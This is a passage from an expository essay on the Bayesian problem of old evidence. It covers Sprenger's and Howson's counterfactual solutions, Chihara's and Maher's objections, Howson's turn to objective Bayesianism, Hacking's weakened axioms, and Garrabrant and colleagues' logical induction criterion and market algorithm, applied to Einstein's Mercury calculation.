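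Eva and Hartmann see no reason why everyone should respect the limit. For example, someone can be nearly certain that it is sunny outside while knowing that she is sitting at her desk and that this has no bearing on the weather. Eva and Hartmann also doubt that the hypothetical scientist's opinions are definite enough, since real scientists with equal knowledge often disagree about how likely a theory makes the data.

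Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, argues that Sprenger has solved the wrong problem. Sprenger's conditions concern someone who does not know E, and Garber had already objected that Einstein did know E. Pregel adds that if the hypothetical scientist's probability for E approaches 1, the third condition comes to require that H ⊢ E be more likely if H is true than if H is false, which is the condition Garber could not explain.

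Sprenger has a better answer than Pregel allows. If Einstein's actual opinions in 1915 matched those the hypothetical scientist would have after learning E, then in the example his confidence in H would start at 0.59 and rise to 0.67 when he discovered H ⊢ E, with E certain throughout. Pregel rejects this answer on the grounds that P(H | H ⊢ E) equals P(H) for Einstein's actual opinions. But he derived that equation for an agent already certain of H ⊢ E, and Sprenger's scientist is not. The answer also helps explain the condition that Garber left unexplained. Once E is known, H ⊢ E is more likely if H is true, because without that entailment, E would have been less likely given H.

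Sprenger still has to give up logical omniscience, and he needs a way to determine the hypothetical scientist's opinions. Howson's counterfactual solution keeps omniscience but has the same difficulty, because it too relies on opinions that nobody actually holds.

### Removing E from background knowledge

Sprenger quotes Howson's 1984 proposal, which measures the support E gives H by how much the agent would change the odds on H "were he now to come to know E". If K is everything the agent knows, including E, the agent must set E aside, assess H on the rest of K, and then see what difference E makes. This is easy in a case like Glymour's coin tosses, since each possible bias of the coin gives the series of tosses a definite probability.

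Chihara objected in 1987 that one cannot simply delete E in this way. A logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from what she knows. If she knows E, she also knows "E or Vulcan exists" and "E or Vulcan does not exist". These two statements together imply E, so deleting E alone achieves nothing. She must also give up at least one of them, and logic does not determine which.

She could instead keep a short list of basic facts and delete E from it, but then the result depends on how she wrote the list. The lists "E; Q" and "E; if E then Q" have the same consequences, but deleting E leaves her knowing Q only if she wrote the first.

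Pregel describes another difficulty that Chihara raised. Scientists know some things that do not follow from E but that they would never have learned without it, such as the results of experiments they did because of E. Going back to a time before anyone knew E would not help with the Mercury case, because Einstein's other beliefs in 1915 were very different from those of an astronomer in 1859. Working out what physicists would have believed in 1915 if nobody had noticed the anomaly seems practically impossible.

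In *The 'old evidence' problem*, Howson called such objections "easily dissolved". According to Patrick Maher's *Subjective and Objective Confirmation* (1996), Howson was prepared to say that whether E confirms H is sometimes indeterminate. Maher adds that a defender need not find exact probabilities, because E confirms H if every reasonable way of removing E leaves P(H | E) greater than P(H). This is a good answer where the alternatives agree, but agreement that E raises the probability of H does not show by how much, and physicists thought that Mercury's motion strongly supported general relativity.

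Eells objects that knowing E might once have saved the agent's life, in which case she would be dead without that knowledge and have no opinions. She might also never have thought of H without it. To avoid these problems, Maher stipulates that she does not know E but has probabilities for both E and H.

His own counterexample still works under this stipulation. Mr Schreiber writes popular novels and takes their popularity as evidence that they are important literature. He knows that unsuccessful novelists often console themselves with the belief that nothing of real value can be popular, which he considers irrational. He also knows that he would believe it himself if he did not know that his own books were popular. On the counterfactual solution, their popularity is therefore not evidence of their importance for him, although he now rightly thinks that it is.

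A defender could ask what Schreiber ought to think if he lacked the information, instead of what he would think. That handles the example, but the probabilities no longer describe his own opinions or dispositions. *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (2025) argues that Howson's strategy has problems with the background knowledge, the degrees of belief and the principle of confirmation itself. It recommends that Bayesians stop defining confirmation as a rise in probability.

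### Probability as a standard of consistency

Chihara later criticised *Scientific Reasoning*, Howson's book with Peter Urbach. Howson answered in "On Chihara's 'The Howson–Urbach Proofs of Bayesian Principles'", which the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Colin Howson (1945-2020)* dates to 1997. The note is not a reply to Chihara's 1987 paper, but it addresses the same objection about omniscience. Howson argued that probability theory no more presupposes logical omniscience than deductive logic does.

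He repeated the comparison in 2017. Church's theorem shows that no computer program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. Nobody concludes from this that logicians should weaken deductive logic. People learn to recognise some logical truths, usually by seeing a proof, and we count people as rational if a good proof can convince them.

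This is a strong reply to the claim that coherent belief is an absurd ideal. A set of beliefs can be inconsistent without anyone noticing, and calling it inconsistent does not imply that anyone is stupid. Likewise, a physicist who assigns probability 0.3 to the true statement H ⊢ E is incoherent but not necessarily irrational. Howson can therefore reject the first step of Chihara's argument, that a rational scientist's degrees of belief are coherent.

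But a standard of consistency does not determine how the physicist should respond when she discovers her mistake. If she believes A, "if A then B" and not-B, she can use logic to show that they cannot all be true, but not to decide which to give up. Likewise, as Garber pointed out against Good, coherence does not determine her new probability for H once she has proved H ⊢ E. Logicians don't have to resolve this, because deductive logic is not a theory of how people should change their minds. Bayesian confirmation theory is supposed to be such a theory, and Garber's historical problem is whether Einstein was right to become more confident.

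Pregel doubts that the ideal of logical omniscience is even a useful approximation. Astronomers had long observed the apparent backward motion of the planets, and Aristarchus had proposed a Sun-centred system eighteen centuries before Copernicus showed that such a system could explain this motion. A logically omniscient astronomer would have seen the connection immediately. If successful science can fall so far short of the ideal, the ideal does not explain why scientific methods are rational.

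### Howson's change of mind

By 2017 Howson had abandoned both subjective Bayesianism, on which probabilities are a person's actual degrees of belief, and his counterfactual solution. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, reports that he confirmed this in correspondence.

His new argument against the counterfactual solution is that it breaks the subjective theory's own rules. A subjective Bayesian's probabilities must reflect what she believes now, and she now believes E. If she calculates with a lower probability for E, her calculation may be valid, but it starts from a premise she is not entitled to. He still rejected Garber-style solutions. Logicians can translate "H ⊢ E" into a statement about numbers, so these solutions imply that a fact of pure arithmetic confirmed a theory of gravity, which he found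 bizarre.

Howson's main complaint was that these solutions get the science wrong. Physicists, including Einstein, said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity, whereas Garber said that the discovery of H ⊢ E did. Howson agreed that the discovery almost certainly raised Einstein's confidence, but denied that this made it the evidence. A drug might also make someone more confident in general relativity without being evidence for it.

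He turned to objective Bayesianism, which treats P(E | H) as a relation between statements, like entailment but with degrees. It is the probability that H and the stated background information give to E, whatever anyone happens to know. In terms of odds, Bayes's theorem then says

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Einstein's figure for the anomaly fell within the astronomers' margin of error, so Howson sets P(E | H) at 1. He treats classical Newtonian theory as the only serious alternative. That theory disagreed sharply with the observations, so P(E | not-H) is very small and the ratio is very large. If the ratio were 10,000, prior odds of 1 to 100 would become 100 to 1.

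Howson does not think the likelihood ratio is enough by itself. Suppose someone tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times and then proposes that the coin gave exactly this frequency of heads and that the moon is mostly green cheese. This hypothesis makes the observed frequency certain, so it has an enormous likelihood ratio over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Only its negligible prior probability keeps it from becoming the more probable hypothesis. For general relativity, he argues that simplicity and expert opinion justify a non-negligible prior probability, and that its exact value hardly matters when the ratio is so large.

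His calculation explains very well why physicists today still count Mercury's orbit as evidence, which is Garber's ahistorical problem. Its treatment of the alternatives is less secure. Newtonian theory with only the known planets makes the anomaly very improbable, but Newtonian theory with Vulcan, or with the ring of matter that the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed, could accommodate it. Eva and Hartmann say that neither was a serious competitor by 1915. If so, P(E | not-H) is small, but this depends on both Newton's equations and a judgement about which rivals to take seriously.

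Such judgements matter more outside physics. In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson analyse a hypothetical murder case in which a local resident saw nobody near the scene except the victim and the defendant. They give this known fact a probability of 0.9 if the defendant is the killer and 0.1 if he only witnessed the murder. The method handles old evidence easily, but they call the figures their own subjective judgements and invite readers to try others.

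Once objective Bayesians leave E out of the background information, they must also answer Chihara's question of what else to leave out with it. This is easier for them than it was for Howson in 1991, because they need not ask what any real person would have believed. But different answers can still give different likelihood ratios.

The historical problem also remains. Howson says his calculation shows how an ideal Bayesian robot might reason "when informed that GR entails M", where GR is general relativity and M is Mercury's motion. But a robot that obeys the probability axioms would already be certain of this entailment, as Einstein was not before November 1915. Howson accepts that learning a logical truth cannot confirm anything in a theory based on the usual axioms, and considers this irrelevant to the problem of old evidence. But he credits Garber with exposing a gap that every kind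 of Bayesian must eventually fill, since mathematicians also speak of how probable a conjecture is. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote but had a very large number of confirming instances.

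## Probabilities for reasoners with limited computation

Mathematicians had good evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, long before anyone proved it. Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, report that several experts found some of the best evidence in a theorem by Pierre Deligne, which establishes a close analogue of the hypothesis in another branch of mathematics. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude in November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language and library for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If mathematical truths count as logical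 truths, a coherent agent would have been certain of the hypothesis all along, so neither Deligne's theorem nor the proof could have made her more confident.

One reply to Chihara accepts this consequence and gives up coherence as the standard for reasoners with limited computation. The new standard must allow logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or mathematics settles but the reasoner has not worked out. It must also rule out enough probability assignments to be a useful standard.

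### Restricting what the bettor knows

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) credits the statistician I. J. Good with recognising in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and with proposing a weaker condition for limited reasoners. Good later wrote of "evolving" probabilities, which change as someone thinks, without any new observation. For example, you may know exactly which program a computer is running to work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but still be unsure what it will print. You could become surer by doing some of the calculation yourself.

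Ian Hacking made a more detailed proposal in 1967, which Eells describes. The usual axioms, stated in terms of logical possibility, give a sentence probability 1 if its negation is not logically possible. Hacking replaces logical possibility with personal possibility, where a sentence is personally possible for an agent if she does not know that it is false. The axioms therefore require probability 1 only for sentences she knows to be true, and require her probabilities to add only for sentences she knows cannot both be true.

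In Hacking's strict sense of "know", someone can know p, know "if p then q", and know that modus ponens is valid, yet not know q because she has never put them together. Otherwise, an agent who knew a few axioms of logic would have to be certain of everything that follows from them. Hacking also assigns probabilities to sentences instead of propositions. Philosophers usually treat logically equivalent sentences as expressing the same proposition, but an agent may know that one is true and be unsure of the other.

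Hacking then changes the Dutch book argument to match. In the usual version, the bettor has no more factual information than the agent but may know any amount of logic. Hacking sees no reason to treat logic differently from facts, so his bettor knows no more than the agent about either. The physicist who sells a ticket on H ⊢ E for 30p is then safe, because the bettor has not done the calculation either. Eells finds it plausible that people can investigate some mathematical questions empirically. His example is the best blackjack strategy, which was too hard to calculate but which people could find by simulating many games on a computer.

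Eells objects that Hacking's standard requires far too little. Suppose an agent pays £1.05 for tickets on a statement and its negation because she has never added the two prices. A bettor who knows no more than she does has not added them either, so he cannot set out to exploit her. The standard therefore requires only that an agent not know she is incoherent. In effect, each agent decides how complicated a logical fact must be before she may overlook it.

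Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that a rule that makes an agent respect an implication once she has proved it does not tell her what to believe beforehand. Before she calculates, the physicist needs to know whether 0.3 is a reasonable probability for H ⊢ E, but Hacking's axioms would allow almost any number.

### How a logical inductor works

Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bettor's computing power instead of his knowledge. They describe a market in which a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at that price.

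The market receives theorems from a deductive process, a computable procedure that adds sentences to a list each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. To value a portfolio of shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far. These assignments resemble the states in Garber's model because they treat a statement beginning with "some" as a simple unit. But prices in this market may break the rules for "and", "or" and "not" for a while, which Garber's agent may never do.

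The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader produces a plan for buying and selling that depends on the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its plan for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if, over time, the highest possible value of its holdings grows without limit while the lowest never falls below some fixed amount. The possible values on a given day are those under the assignments that the list has not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

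Suppose, for example, that A has a price of $0.60 and B a price of $0.40 when the deductive process proves that A implies B. A trader that sells one share of A and buys one share of B gains $0.20 in cash. It must pay $1 if A is true and will receive $1 if B is true.

| A | B | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | $0.20 |
| False | True | $1.20 |
| False | False | $0.20 |
| True | False | −$0.80 (ruled out by the proof) |

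After the proof, the trade is no longer a gamble and is worth at least 20 cents, even if nobody ever finds out whether A or B is true. If the prices stayed the same, a trader could repeat the trade every day and gain without limit. A logical inductor's price for A can therefore exceed its price for B by any fixed amount, such as one cent, on only finitely many days. Under the traditional Dutch book argument, a single guaranteed loss is enough to make an agent irrational, but a logical inductor can suffer many such losses as long as their total stays bounded.

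Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can set prices that meet this criterion. Each day, it takes four steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all the efficiently computable ones, where n is the number of the day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
3. It combines all the orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets.
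4. It searches for prices at which the combined order would gain at most $1/2ⁿ, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total of less than $1, so it cannot exploit the market. If any individual trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, because it places a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its losses from the other traders' orders are limited. Therefore, no individual trader can exploit the market.

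The search for prices always succeeds because the amount each trader buys or sells must vary continuously with prices. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise, it would make money at every price. But a trader that responds continuously, buying at low prices and selling at high ones, must make no trade at some price in between, and the program can choose that price.

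### Guarantees in the long run

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. The probability of every theorem approaches 1, and if A provably implies B, the limiting probability of A is no higher than that of B. A sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

A reasoner can easily become certain of every theorem in the limit, for example by giving each sentence probability 0 until someone proves it. The more impressive results concern sentences that the deductive process has not yet reached. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though no general proof of this exists, and takes longer and longer to run as the input grows. Anyone can prove that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running it, but the run may finish long after day n. Garrabrant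 and colleagues prove that the day-n price of the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these underpriced sentences and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones. The prices of the three possible outputs also come to add up to about 1, even while nobody knows which output is correct.

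When no efficient method can predict the answers, the prices approach the frequency of true answers. For example, in a series of digits of π so remote that no trader can predict them better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% for later digits. Each price moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles that digit. This improves on Garber's model, which would allow an agent to give the sentence 90% as well as 10%.

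However, all these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could ruin a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day, for instance by setting them all to 0, and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days.

There is also no program that can calculate how long each theorem's price will take to approach 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every probability below 1, a day after which the price would stay above that probability if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever at or below a probability after the day calculated for it. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would find a proof. If not, its limiting price would be below 1, so the check would eventually find such a price. This would be a mechanical test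 for whether a sentence is a theorem, and no such test exists for theories as strong as Peano arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. It searches for prices by brute force, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but many practical methods that combine predictors use the same basic idea. They hope logical induction will similarly help AI researchers who want guarantees about systems that reason about computer programs or themselves. They wrote that nobody had yet tested whether a practical version with a few fast traders would work well.

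The theorems apply only to systems that meet the criterion, so they are not evidence about the probabilities that existing AI models give to mathematical claims. Testing a model could show whether its answers so far were coherent or accurate, but not whether it was a logical inductor, because a logical inductor could have produced any finite record of probabilities.

### How far this meets Eells's demands

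Eells wanted the logic an agent must know to depend on how difficult it is, or else rationality to come in degrees. Logical induction comes closer to this than Hacking's proposal did. The traders' computing power does not depend on which mistakes the reasoner has noticed, so a reasoner cannot protect itself by overlooking them. The framework also allows for degrees, since admitting only faster and simpler traders makes the standard easier to meet and admitting more powerful ones makes it harder. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition of efficiency partly for mathematical convenience.

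But the logical induction criterion concerns the difficulty of recognising patterns in endless series of sentences, while Eells was concerned with individual facts. He thought that Hacking required too little of a rational agent, and this criterion requires nothing on any particular day. Like Garber's agent, a logical inductor can give "for all x, if x is F then x is F" a probability of 0.5 today and tomorrow, provided that it does not do so forever. Nor can the criterion be used to assess Einstein, because his opinions up to November 1915 are a finite record.

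A defender could appeal to the algorithm instead of the criterion, since the algorithm sets definite prices every day. But these prices depend on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, because earlier traders have more influence. No order is uniquely correct, so choosing one resembles choosing a Bayesian prior. Two reasoners who chose different orders could disagree about H ⊢ E for a very long time.

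Like Howson, Garrabrant and colleagues keep coherence as an ideal, but they add a condition on how a reasoner's beliefs approach it. The condition is informative about a reasoner who thinks forever, but much less useful to a physicist who wants to know what to believe now.

### Old evidence in a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues cite Garber and Jeffrey's suggestion that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help with old evidence. They list 17 properties that good reasoning under logical uncertainty might have. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and traders cannot exploit it, which are two of the 17. They proved that ten others follow, but these twelve do not include the proper use of old evidence.

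They say that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence only in a "weak sense", because their prices increasingly reflect patterns in data they already have. In their view, a strong solution would explain how to generate new scientific theories, whereas a logical inductor tries every efficient method of detecting patterns. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), is more cautious and says it is unclear whether logical inductors take advantage of old evidence.

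Garber's problem differs slightly from that of inventing theories, because Einstein already had his theory when he calculated what it implied for Mercury. The framework can include sentences about observations as well as mathematics, so we can apply it to Einstein's case. Suppose E is already on the list and the deductive process now adds "if H then E". This rules out only the assignments in which H is true and E is false, which adding E had already ruled out. The new theorem therefore gives traders no new risk-free profit, and the criterion does not require the price of H to rise.

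If the calculation had instead shown that H implies not-E, H would have been false in every remaining assignment, and its probability would have had to approach 0. A logical inductor must therefore eventually reject a theory that contradicts known facts, but it need not raise a theory's probability for implying them.

"If H then E" is weaker than H ⊢ E, but a logical inductor can also assign a probability to H ⊢ E itself, if someone writes H as a set of axioms. Traders might then buy H when they learn H ⊢ E, because theories that implied known facts had done well in the past. This plausibly explains why physicists became more confident in general relativity, but it requires that such a pattern exist and that traders have had time to profit from it. Like Garber's model, logical induction does not establish when learning H ⊢ E should raise the probability of H. It offers a better account than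 his of what to believe about H ⊢ E before proving it, at least in the long run.

One can still calculate a degree of support from the prices. Suppose the prices on the day before the proof match the physicist's earlier probabilities of 0.2 for H and 0.4 for H given H ⊢ E. A Bayesian who learned H ⊢ E would then have to raise the probability of H to 0.4, but a logical inductor would not have to, because the criterion does not fix the price of H on any particular day.

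Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker long-run connection between present and future prices. Further along an efficiently computable series of sentences, each sentence's price gets closer to the reasoner's own expectation of what that price will be at a chosen later date. A reasoner that expects to become more confident in H if a calculation succeeds should therefore expect to become less confident if it fails. This prevents it from counting every possible result as support for H, but does not determine how much learning that H ⊢ E should raise its confidence.

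The rise in the price of H on the day of the proof would also be hard to explain, because the price depends on the combined orders of a very large number of traders, all responding to one another's effects on the market. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent" and leave open whether there is a more principled account of how a single logical discovery should change a probability.
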